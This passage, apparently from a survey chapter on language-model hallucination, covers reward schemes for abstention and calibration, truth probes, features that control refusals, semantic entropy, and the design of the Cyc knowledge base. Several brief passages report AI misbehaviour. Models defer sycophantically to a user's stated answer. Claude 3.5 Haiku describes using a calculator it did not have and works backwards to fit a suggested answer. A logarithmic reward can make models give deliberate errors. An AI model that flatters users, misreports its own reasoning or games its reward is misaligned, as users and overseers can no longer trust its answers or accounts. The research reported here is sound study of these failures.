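OpenAI's o3 was right more often than o1 but also hallucinated twice as often, which can happen if o3 attempted more answers. The accuracy and hallucination rates add up to 92% for o3 and 63% for o1, which suggests that o1 much more often gave no answer. Willison doubted that one internal benchmark with few published details deserved dozens of headlines. The comparison is also weak evidence against reinforcement learning, because OpenAI used that method to train both models.

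Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, made a cleaner comparison by testing the same models before and after such training. They trained four small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition math problems. To measure abstention, they had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite problems to make them unanswerable. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. Without the words "starting with 1", nobody can work out which number is missing. A model trained in the standard way assumed there had been 18 numbers and answered 37.

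Every prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. One model did so 30% of the time before training and 8% after on UMWP, a set of unanswerable problems written by people. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a point for answering "I don't know" to those. The table compares standard training with training on this mixture. SelfAware contains unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, and MATH-500 contains ordinary math problems.

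| Model | Abstention on UMWP | Abstention on SelfAware | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

The smallest model learned to abstain reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. Accuracy fell more on some other tests, by up to 10 points on a set of only 40 competition problems. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

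Training on altered mathematics problems changed how models handled questions about aliens, which is encouraging. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the study does not show whether these models also began to refuse factual questions they could have answered. On answerable problems, "I don't know" and a wrong answer both still received no reward, so a model unsure of its own ability had no incentive to admit it rather than guess.

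### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward can also depend on how sure the model says it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer followed by a number, its confidence that the answer was right. The reward is

R = c − (s − c)²

where s is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists introduced to grade forecasts.

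| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating a confidence s equal to p. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

Not every scoring rule for forecasts works here. Suppose the researchers had used the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, so training would favour deliberate errors. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this effect in practice. Under some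 rewards, small Qwen and Gemma models abstained more as their accuracy fell, apparently because the experiment counted an abstention as a wrong answer and the models could be certain of being marked wrong. The behaviour did not appear when the logarithmic term was scaled down enough to remove the incentive.

The Brier version avoids this problem but has a milder one. An answer with a 10% chance of being right scores only 0.01 on average, barely more than an answer that is certain to be wrong, so the model has little incentive to improve on questions it almost always gets wrong.

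Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and deliberately removed some of the paragraphs that were needed. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, on these questions and on six other sets:

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
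|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model does badly here because this test uses the confidence the model states in writing, whereas base models are often well calibrated in the probabilities they give to their answers. Training for correctness alone worsened calibration on other tasks. The combined reward nearly removed the calibration error on the original task and lowered accuracy by about one point. On other tasks, stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, only slightly better than a separate judge achieved.

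Later work has tried to train models to decide whether to answer, instead of training them to give a confidence score. *CalibraRL* (2026), designed for models that look up documents before answering, combines a Brier penalty with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for an error. Its reward for abstaining on a question depends on how reliable the model's other responses to that question were.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single model was trained to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues had proposed stating such targets in tests. In an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, the model hallucinated about as often whatever the target was. The 2026 paper traces that failure to the step in GRPO that divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

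In the group of eight responses with two right and six wrong, for example, each wrong answer loses 1 point when the target is 50% and 9 points when it is 90%. But after the division, the advantages are 1.73 for right answers and −0.58 for wrong ones in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect on what the model learns from this group. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

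He and colleagues dropped the division, but this exposed a second problem. The penalty grows without limit as the target nears 100%, so a few questions with high targets could dominate training. They therefore multiplied all the rewards for a given target p by (1 − p)ᵇ, with b rising from 0 to 1 during training. Because this factor is positive and the same for all three outcomes, it does not change whether answering beats abstaining.

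With these changes, a model with 4 billion parameters did adapt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, its average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. A model with 30 billion parameters came much closer when the researchers pooled all the questions. It missed its targets by an average of 0.1 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a model trained with the method of Damani and colleagues.

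The pooled figure includes weaker results on SimpleQA-Verified, a version of the short factual test. The larger model got only 8% right there when it had to answer everything, and it missed its targets by 37 points on average. He and colleagues also calculated a score that subtracts p points for an error, adds 1 − p for a right answer and gives zero for an abstention. The model scored −0.13, which is better than the −0.31 from ordinary training on correctness but worse than the zero it would get by never answering. Their method works best where a model can solve some of the problems and tell which ones. It works least well on obscure facts, where the error bound for base models is strongest.

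### Can incentives supply grounding?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that changing the rewards leaves the cause of hallucination in place, because the cause is the design of the transformer itself. In their account, a transformer stores associations between tokens and has no link to what the words refer to. It must always produce a continuation, so it can only guess, and where its training text is sparse, it fills the gap with whatever fits. It has no internal state that corresponds to not knowing, so "I don't know" is only another pattern of text, which appears when a prompt resembles the ones that called for it in training. Rewards can make this pattern more frequent, they say, but cannot teach the model when it applies.

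*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) reports experiments with 17,726 questions about American rivers, which the researchers built from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. In one condition, they trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the model's wrong answers. After this training, 56.7% of the model's abstentions were appropriate, and its accuracy was 8.6%, down from 16.7%.

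In another condition, a language model looked up facts in a database of about 118,000 statements, and a symbolic checker, the "Licensing Oracle", compared each claim in its draft with the database. The system abstained if the database did not support a claim. Its accuracy was 89.1%, every abstention was appropriate, and it gave no false answers to questions that the database could not answer. A smaller test on philosophers and their influences gave almost the same figures. This design resembles the hybrid that Lenat and Marcus wanted, in which the language model provides fluency and a symbolic system provides truth.

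Ackermann and Emanuilov's experiment does not test the claim about incentives, because they taught the model to abstain by having it imitate examples, not by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones. They also ran it only once, with one small model. They call 56.7% barely better than chance, but the rate expected by chance need not be 50%. If a model abstained at random, its abstentions would be right as often as questions in the set warranted one.

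The Oracle's perfect scores also follow largely from how the researchers defined them. An abstention counts as appropriate if the database does not support the claim, which is also when the Oracle abstains. The evaluation assumed that the system extracts every claim from the text without error. A language model had filled in about 15% of the attributes in the database, and the Oracle would approve any that were false. Looking facts up without a checker gave practically the same accuracy, 89.5%, though without a way to abstain.

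The theoretical argument also has a gap. "I don't know" is itself a continuation, so having to produce one does not force a model to invent an answer. If something inside the model differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't, a reward could link abstaining to that difference. The results of Damani and colleagues suggest that such a difference exists. On the six tasks outside its training, their model gave higher confidence to a right answer than to a wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 50%, the same as chance, for the model trained on correctness alone. The near-perfect calibration on the original task is weaker evidence, because a model can detect that a paragraph is missing without assessing its own knowledge.

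A figure of 68% is well below what a reliable system needs, but it would be hard to explain if a model's state carried no information about whether its answer is right. Kalai and colleagues add that recognizing when an answer is uncertain can be easier than getting it right. A small model that has learned no Māori can respond "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while one that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

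Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that a reward cannot supply a fact the model never encountered, but their Oracle cannot supply a fact missing from its database either. Their distinction between incentives and grounding is also less clear when training uses verifiers. When a verifier runs the model's code and the code fails, training changes the model's parameters in response to an event outside the text, although this signal is narrow.

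### Where no verifier exists

The methods described so far work best for questions with short, known answers. There is no answer key for a legal memo, a summary of a patient's options or the biography of a minor politician. A single score for a whole biography also gives little indication of which of its fifty claims are false. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, but accept that measuring degrees of hallucination would be more natural for long texts.

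For such tasks, developers can pay experts to check each claim, which is slow, or use another language model as the judge. Mohsin and colleagues warn that model judges favour longer responses even when these contain errors, and often mark fluent falsehoods as correct. Training against such a judge rewards any answer it accepts, so the judge's scores push the model back towards plausible text, as the corpus did earlier.

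Even a claim that looks easy to check, such as whether a cited article exists, can take a lot of work to verify because it means searching the published literature. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to do this, and discovered during the study that its searches had become less reliable. It was failing to confirm real works, which made the models being tested look worse than they were. If its verdicts had been used as a training reward, those models would have been penalized for citing real articles.

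The other possibility is to train on questions that a program can check and rely on the habit carrying over to other questions. The evidence for this is mixed. The abstention that Shi and colleagues' models learned in mathematics carried over to unanswerable questions of fact, and the Brier reward roughly halved calibration error on unfamiliar tasks compared with the base model. But both studies tested transfer on other short-answer questions, which the researchers could still mark.

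## What models represent about truth and their own knowledge

Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument against relying on rewards depends on the claim that a transformer has no internal state corresponding to not knowing. Researchers can test this claim by asking models how sure they are, by reading and altering their internal activity, and by comparing repeated answers to the same question.

### Asking a model how sure it is

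*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), published a year before Lenat and Marcus's critique, tested Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, then was shown its answer and asked whether it was true or false. When the prompt included a few examples of the task, the answers that the largest model rated as more likely true than false were right much more often than its answers in general. Models of every size were worse at judging the answers of large models than those of small ones, presumably because a capable model's mistakes tend to be plausible.

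The researchers also trained models to predict success before answering. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from a model. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". The model then learned to predict the label from the question alone. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a question the model could usually answer got a higher rating than one it usually couldn't. Random ratings would score 0.5 and perfect ratings 1.

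| Test questions | After training on trivia only | After training on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia alone helped with every other kind of question, but the model's ratings no longer matched its actual success rates. In story completion, for example, it rated everything low.

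A model could do well on this test by learning which questions are hard for anyone, without any information about itself. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own successes better than the other's, but only slightly, so the predictions may depend in large part on how hard the question is.

### Confidence after post-training

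The best-known evidence on post-training is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each option. It then grouped the options by probability and plotted how often those in each group were correct. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the bars lie along the diagonal, where the assigned probability equals the share of options that are correct. The base model's bars were close to the diagonal, but after post-training the bars for the same questions were well away from it.

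Post-training may still leave the information intact. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences also looked badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and at 2.5 a 95–5 split becomes roughly 76–24. The training had exaggerated the models' confidence, but that confidence still tracked how likely they were to be right. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no single temperature could repair.

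Companies often hide these probabilities in newer chatbots, so recent studies ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 models and graded them by average Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103 each, but five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

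The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a low score does not by itself show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right. Stating 82.7% confidence every time would have given it a score of 0.143 (0.827 × 0.173). Its actual score was lower, so its confidence must have varied with its correctness. Some of that was easy, because a quarter of the questions asked about things only someone present could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105 despite getting only 70.5% right, which suggests the volunteer was better at recognising guesses. But the volunteer would also have known when a search had succeeded.

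*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Because it rated nearly every answer above 90%, users could learn little from the ratings about which answers to doubt. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of ratings and was better calibrated.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave the Ultra version of the same OpenAI model a harder task. The model chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and gave a probability of success for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that a conjecture it solved had a higher rating than one it failed to solve about 71% of the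 time. The model could not have learned from its training text which conjectures it would solve, although it could have learned which ones experts consider difficult.

### Reading truth from activations

A model's stated confidence is generated text, and post-training can change it. Another approach is to look for the signal inside the network. As a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token.

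A probe is a simple classifier that works on these numbers. To build one, researchers run true and false statements through the model and record the activations at the final full stop, which can draw on the whole sentence. They then fit one weight per number so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the list of activations, μ is its average over the training statements and w is the list of weights. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, so a sum of 2 becomes 88% and a sum of −2 becomes 12%. Fitting w does not change the model. Researchers call w a "truth direction" and test it on statements they did not use to fit it.

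In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple factual sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer of Llama-3.1-8B onwards, the probes separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 gave almost exactly reversed results on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", classifying true sentences as false and false ones as true.

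A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would make this mistake, so the "truth" signal at these layers may be closer to plausibility. But in the middle layers, probes trained only on the positive sentences also classified the negated ones correctly, so by then the model had taken account of the "not". Probes were less reliable on statements that take several steps to check, such as arithmetic or a count of how many of five cities are in Germany.

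In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth also work on other kinds. They used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of statements, about definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 AUROC on its own kind and also did well on the others.

The probes failed on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers recorded the model's answer to a science question, then asked again with a biography of the user added, such as someone with a PhD in mathematics who believed the answer was (A). The model sometimes switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored only about 0.55 at detecting these switches, barely above chance. A probe trained on all the kinds of data did well, so the activations did differ, but that probe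 could be detecting deference to the user as well as falsehood.

Post-training seems to make this problem worse. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

Probes can also fail when only the form of the text changes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) retested eight earlier probes and found that one trained on plain factual statements could struggle with conversations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work in which a change of style alone reduced probes to chance performance. A developer who relied on a probe to catch false answers would therefore need to test it on the kind of conversations users have.

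### Turning refusals on and off

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses a signal, researchers alter it and see whether the answer changes.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied how Google's Gemma 2 models represent known and unknown names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if the model got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many components, or "features", only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the features for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

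These features affected what the model did. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma 2 model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could also refuse a question about a famous player. When they removed that feature's influence, refusals fell sharply. In one example, the model declined a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but invented an answer once they strengthened the "known" feature. These changes were large, about twice the normal size of the activations, but the researchers compared them with random features of the same strength. The effects were weaker in larger models.

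The features that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names came from the base model, yet they controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training appears to have connected this existing distinction to refusing. This is evidence against the claim that pretraining leaves nothing for a reward to reinforce.

The smaller Gemma 2 model leaned towards "yes" when asked if it was sure it knew a particular film or player, even for names that were unknown to it. Its activations distinguished known from unknown names better than its answers did.

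Ferrando and colleagues also searched for a feature that predicted wrong answers to questions the model did not refuse. The best one, in an earlier small Gemma model, had an AUROC of 0.73. It also responded to sentences such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation, so it seems to represent missing information in general, whether in a news story or in the model's own answer.

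### A familiar name and a missing fact

Anthropic researchers gave a more detailed account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in the company's online series Transformer Circuits Thread. They traced which features influenced one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. When they had it continue plain text as a base model would, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". As a chatbot, it replied that it could not find a sports figure of that name. Their explanation of the difference runs as follows:

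1. Any question in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so refusal is the default.
2. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the refusal.
3. If the model has learned a lot about the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both groups. This happens with Michael Jordan, and the model answers "Basketball".
4. If it has learned nothing about the name, as with Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses the refusal.
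5. If the name is familiar but the particular fact is missing, the familiar name can switch off the refusal anyway. The model then gives the most plausible answer it can.

The example of the last step is a request to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher. The model named a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not confidently name one.

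The researchers tested the account by changing the features. Strengthening the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. For Karpathy, several of those features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. But strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and many of the effects required very strong changes. The researchers studied only a handful of prompts and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

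If the account is broadly right, the model tracks whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether it has learned the fact. This would help explain why invented references, such as the one ChatGPT gave the physician, often name real experts, since a familiar name may turn off a refusal.

The same research also found that the model's explanations did not always match its calculations. When a problem involved the square root of 0.64, the model did work out the root of 64. When it involved the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no trace of a calculation. If the user suggested a final answer, the model worked backwards to find an intermediate step that would lead to it. This supports the suspicion that when GPT-4 wrote out checks of prime numbers in 2023, it was sometimes only imitating a check.

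### Agreement between samples

A simpler method needs no access to the network. If a model is guessing, repeated answers to the same question should vary. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, measures how much they vary in meaning. A program samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Kadavath and colleagues give five sample answers to the question of who was the third president of the United States, and these form the second row of the table. The other rows are invented. (The right answer is Thomas Jefferson.)

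| Five sampled answers | Size of each group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Jefferson", "Thomas Jefferson", "It was Jefferson", "President Jefferson", "T. Jefferson" | 5 | 0 |
| James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson, George Washington | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 |
| James Monroe, five times | 5 | 0 |

Without grouping by meaning, the five wordings in the first row would count as five different answers and produce the highest possible score, 1.61.

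As the third row shows, semantic entropy gives a model that repeats the same mistake every time the same score as one that is always right. This is likely to happen with popular misconceptions. The method can detect a guess at an obscure birthday, where one date is as plausible as another, but not an error that the model has learned thoroughly. Answering twice and abstaining if the answers disagree has the same weakness.

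### Having the facts and taking a shortcut

Hu and colleagues' test with pairs of similar scientists can distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to use it. They found the pairs by removing the names from profiles linked to Wikipedia and using a program to look for close matches. Google's Gemini then wrote the descriptions, each with its decisive fact, and the model being tested had to choose between the two names.

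In separate prompts, the researchers asked about the decisive fact for each scientist. If a model answered both questions correctly but chose the wrong scientist, a lack of knowledge probably did not cause the error.

| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when both facts were right | Share of all wrong choices made with both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
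| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 2.6% | 80.4% |

Guessing between two names would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of 34.5% is poor for a model that has just shown it has both facts. When the researchers put both profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no mistakes and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could compare the scientists when given the facts, but often failed to retrieve and apply those facts unprompted. Longer reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT slightly and Gemini not at all. Gemini's low error rates may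 partly reflect its role in writing the questions.

Missing knowledge, part of the 2023 diagnosis, therefore explains only some of these errors. Hu and colleagues blame shortcuts learned from frequent associations in the training text. They suggest that particular associations matter, such as one between a scientist and a prize. A general preference for the more famous scientist does not fit the data, because every configuration made fewer mistakes when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Claude with low thinking, for instance, was wrong 17.4% of the time in those cases and 34.2% otherwise. The researchers could not see the training data, so the role of particular associations remains a hypothesis.

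A second test put the decisive information in the prompt. In one of its 500 everyday questions, a tester is waiting at a pad to check a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. At least one model recommended walking. DeepSeek's chat model got 36.4% of these questions wrong, Claude 16.2%, GPT 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%.

The usual detectors did little to reveal Llama-3.1-8B's errors about scientists. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and three detectors that use the model's activations scored between 0.57 and 0.66. Many of the wrong answers were confident and consistent. The questions were designed to trick the model, so detectors may do better on ordinary ones, but consistent mistakes are the kind users are least likely to notice.

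### Signals, use and belief

The evidence refutes the claim that a model trained on plausible text contains nothing that tracks correctness, but a model that contains such a signal does not necessarily use it in its answers. Ying and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B's activations along different truth directions and measured how this changed the odds of the right answer to a factual question over a wrong one. Most directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds, by about 5% on average. The general direction, which was the best at recognising truth across all the kinds, lowered them by about 7%. A signal that helps to monitor a model may therefore be of no use for correcting it. Even the helpful directions mainly strengthened right answers that were already more likely, and did little where the wrong answer was more likely.

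It is unclear whether any of these signals amounts to a belief. *The Truth Was Never Gone* summarises an argument by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that existing probes are unlikely to measure what a model believes. One of their reasons is that the probes do not generalise. A person who believes that Paris is in France will also reject the statement that it isn't, and will use the belief when planning a trip. The early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues fail on negated statements, though the middle-layer probes handle them correctly. In the scientist experiments, the models had facts that they did not use.

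A model's belief can also be false. If most of its training text named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model might give that answer with high confidence, repeat it in every sample and represent it internally as true. Detecting the mistake would require information from outside the model. One of Hu and colleagues' detectors used such information. It was a program that checked Llama's answers against both scientists' full profiles, and it had an AUROC of 0.99.

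## Cyc and the hybrid that Lenat and Marcus proposed

The program that caught Llama's mistakes about scientists relied on having full profiles to check them against. Lenat and Marcus wanted Cyc to do a similar job for common sense. Cyc would not need to store every statement, because it can derive new ones from general rules.

### How Cyc works

Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a consortium of industry and government in Austin, Texas. According to *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016), the plan was to spend ten years encoding 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia (the name comes from "encyclopedia"), together with everything a reader must already know to understand them. Encoding this unwritten background soon became the main task. Lenat's (1995) examples of it include the facts that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half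 a table is not a table.

Cyc's staff write such knowledge by hand. One method is to read random pieces of text and look for places where the writer relies on the reader's common sense. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet." Here "its" refers to the horse, but with "roof" in place of "head" it would refer to the barn. To work this out, a program needs the information that horses have heads and barns don't. The staff member makes each statement as general as it can be while still usually being true, in this case "animals have heads". Other statements follow that nobody would think of writing down, such as that a horse keeps the same head all its life.

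Generalising greatly reduces the number of rules that people have to write. A separate rule for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, such as "no moose is a mouse", would take on the order of 100 million rules. The team instead gave Cyc the biological classification of species and a single rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. From this, Cyc can conclude that Bullwinkle the Moose is not Mickey Mouse.

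The statements are in a logical language called CycL. Lenat and Marcus write "People love their children" in logic as

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

In words, every person loves their children. Almost every rule in Cyc is true by default, which means it can have exceptions, and those exceptions can have exceptions too. For example, teachers are typically sedentary, but gym teachers are not. A particular gym teacher may still be sedentary.

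Statements also belong to contexts, which Cyc's developers call microtheories. Cyc can name several Jedi in its *Star Wars* context and answer that there are none in its real-world context, without contradicting itself. Contexts also keep statements short, since statements in a 2023 context don't each have to include the year. Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts when the paper appeared.

Because the rules have exceptions, Cyc often finds arguments both for and against the same answer. It collects them all and applies further rules to decide between them, such as choosing the more specific argument. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc concludes that he speaks Basque. Most people in Vitoria actually speak Spanish at home, so a sensible rule would give the wrong answer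 here because the premise is false.

### From a first step to a smile

Lenat and Marcus work through one question to show how the reasoning goes. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The description of the situation, in logic, has a person, the person's daughter and an event in which the daughter walks. It adds that the person sees this event and that the daughter took part in no earlier walking event. Six common-sense rules link the situation to the question:

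- **A1:** People love their children.
- **A2:** Finding out that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes a person happy.
- **A3:** People smile when something makes them happy.
- **A4:** Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment for people.
- **A5:** Someone who sees an event knows who is doing what.
- **A6:** A person's daughter is one of their children.

The reasoner assumes the opposite of what it is trying to show, that the parent is not smiling. It then combines statements in pairs until it reaches a contradiction. Lenat and Marcus spell out the first two steps and say that about half a dozen more complete the argument. With their rules, it runs roughly like this:

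1. Daughters are children (A6) and people love their children (A1), so people love their daughters.
2. The girl is this person's daughter, so the parent loves her.
3. She has never walked before, so this walk is a significant accomplishment (A4).
4. The parent sees the event, so the parent knows that the daughter is walking (A5).
5. The parent has found out that a loved one accomplished something significant, so the parent is happy (A2).
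6. The parent is therefore smiling (A3).
7. This contradicts the assumption, so the assumption is false and the answer is yes.

If a user asks why it gave an answer, Cyc returns this chain, with the source of every fact and rule in it. Templates turn the CycL into stilted but readable English. This explanation records the reasoning that produced the answer, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it computed a cosine referred to a calculator that the model did not have.

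The example also shows how much has to be explicit. Seeing a child walk isn't enough to know that she has never walked before, and under A5 the parent learns only who did what. Step 5 therefore needs another rule, perhaps that parents usually know whether their child can walk. A4 applies to people, but the formal description doesn't include the fact that the daughter is a person. Human readers fill these gaps without noticing, but somebody has to write each missing rule for Cyc.

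### Why Cyc has 1,100 reasoners

The more a logical language can express, the harder it is to reason in it quickly. A knowledge graph stores simple links, such as "Andorra is a country", and a program can follow them fast. But it has no variables, so it cannot express that every Swede has a mother and that the mothers differ. First-order logic can express this, and CycL also allows statements about other statements, which a system needs to represent what one government wants another to worry about.

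In languages this expressive, a general search for a proof may never end if the conclusion does not follow. Even when it does follow, the search is usually too slow. For example, if every statement could combine with 100 others, there would be 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible chains of ten steps. Most symbolic systems therefore use a less expressive language.

Cyc keeps the expressive language but does most of its reasoning in other forms. It can store the same statement in several ways, and it has over 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast on particular kinds of problem, up from 20 in 1989. To establish that Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover might have to follow dozens of links from one place to a larger one. A specialised reasoner works out all such chains in advance, so Cyc can look up the answer in one step. Other reasoners solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations.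 Cyc applies the most efficient reasoner that can make progress on a problem, and repeats this until it has solved the problem or run out of time.

Cyc used to rely on a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat writes in a footnote that the team noticed that, over decades, more than a million queries in a row had reached the prover and timed out. They quietly switched it off about ten years before the paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

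This was sensible engineering, but it qualifies the paper's claim that Cyc reasons in higher-order logic in real time. Cyc can store whatever CycL can express, but it can draw a conclusion only if one of its specialised reasoners reaches it in time. When Cyc is too slow in a new application, the team shows its chain of steps to human experts, asks how they avoid needing so many, and often writes a new reasoner based on their answers. A new subject can therefore require new programs as well as new rules.

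By 2023, building the knowledge base had taken about 2,000 person-years. Liu's 2025 critical history, *Cyc*, puts the total at 30 million rules and $200 million, or a little under $7 per rule. Cycorp, the company Lenat founded in the 1990s to develop Cyc, tried larger teams, but they generally produced less in total because their work was less coherent.

### Five ways to join Cyc to a language model

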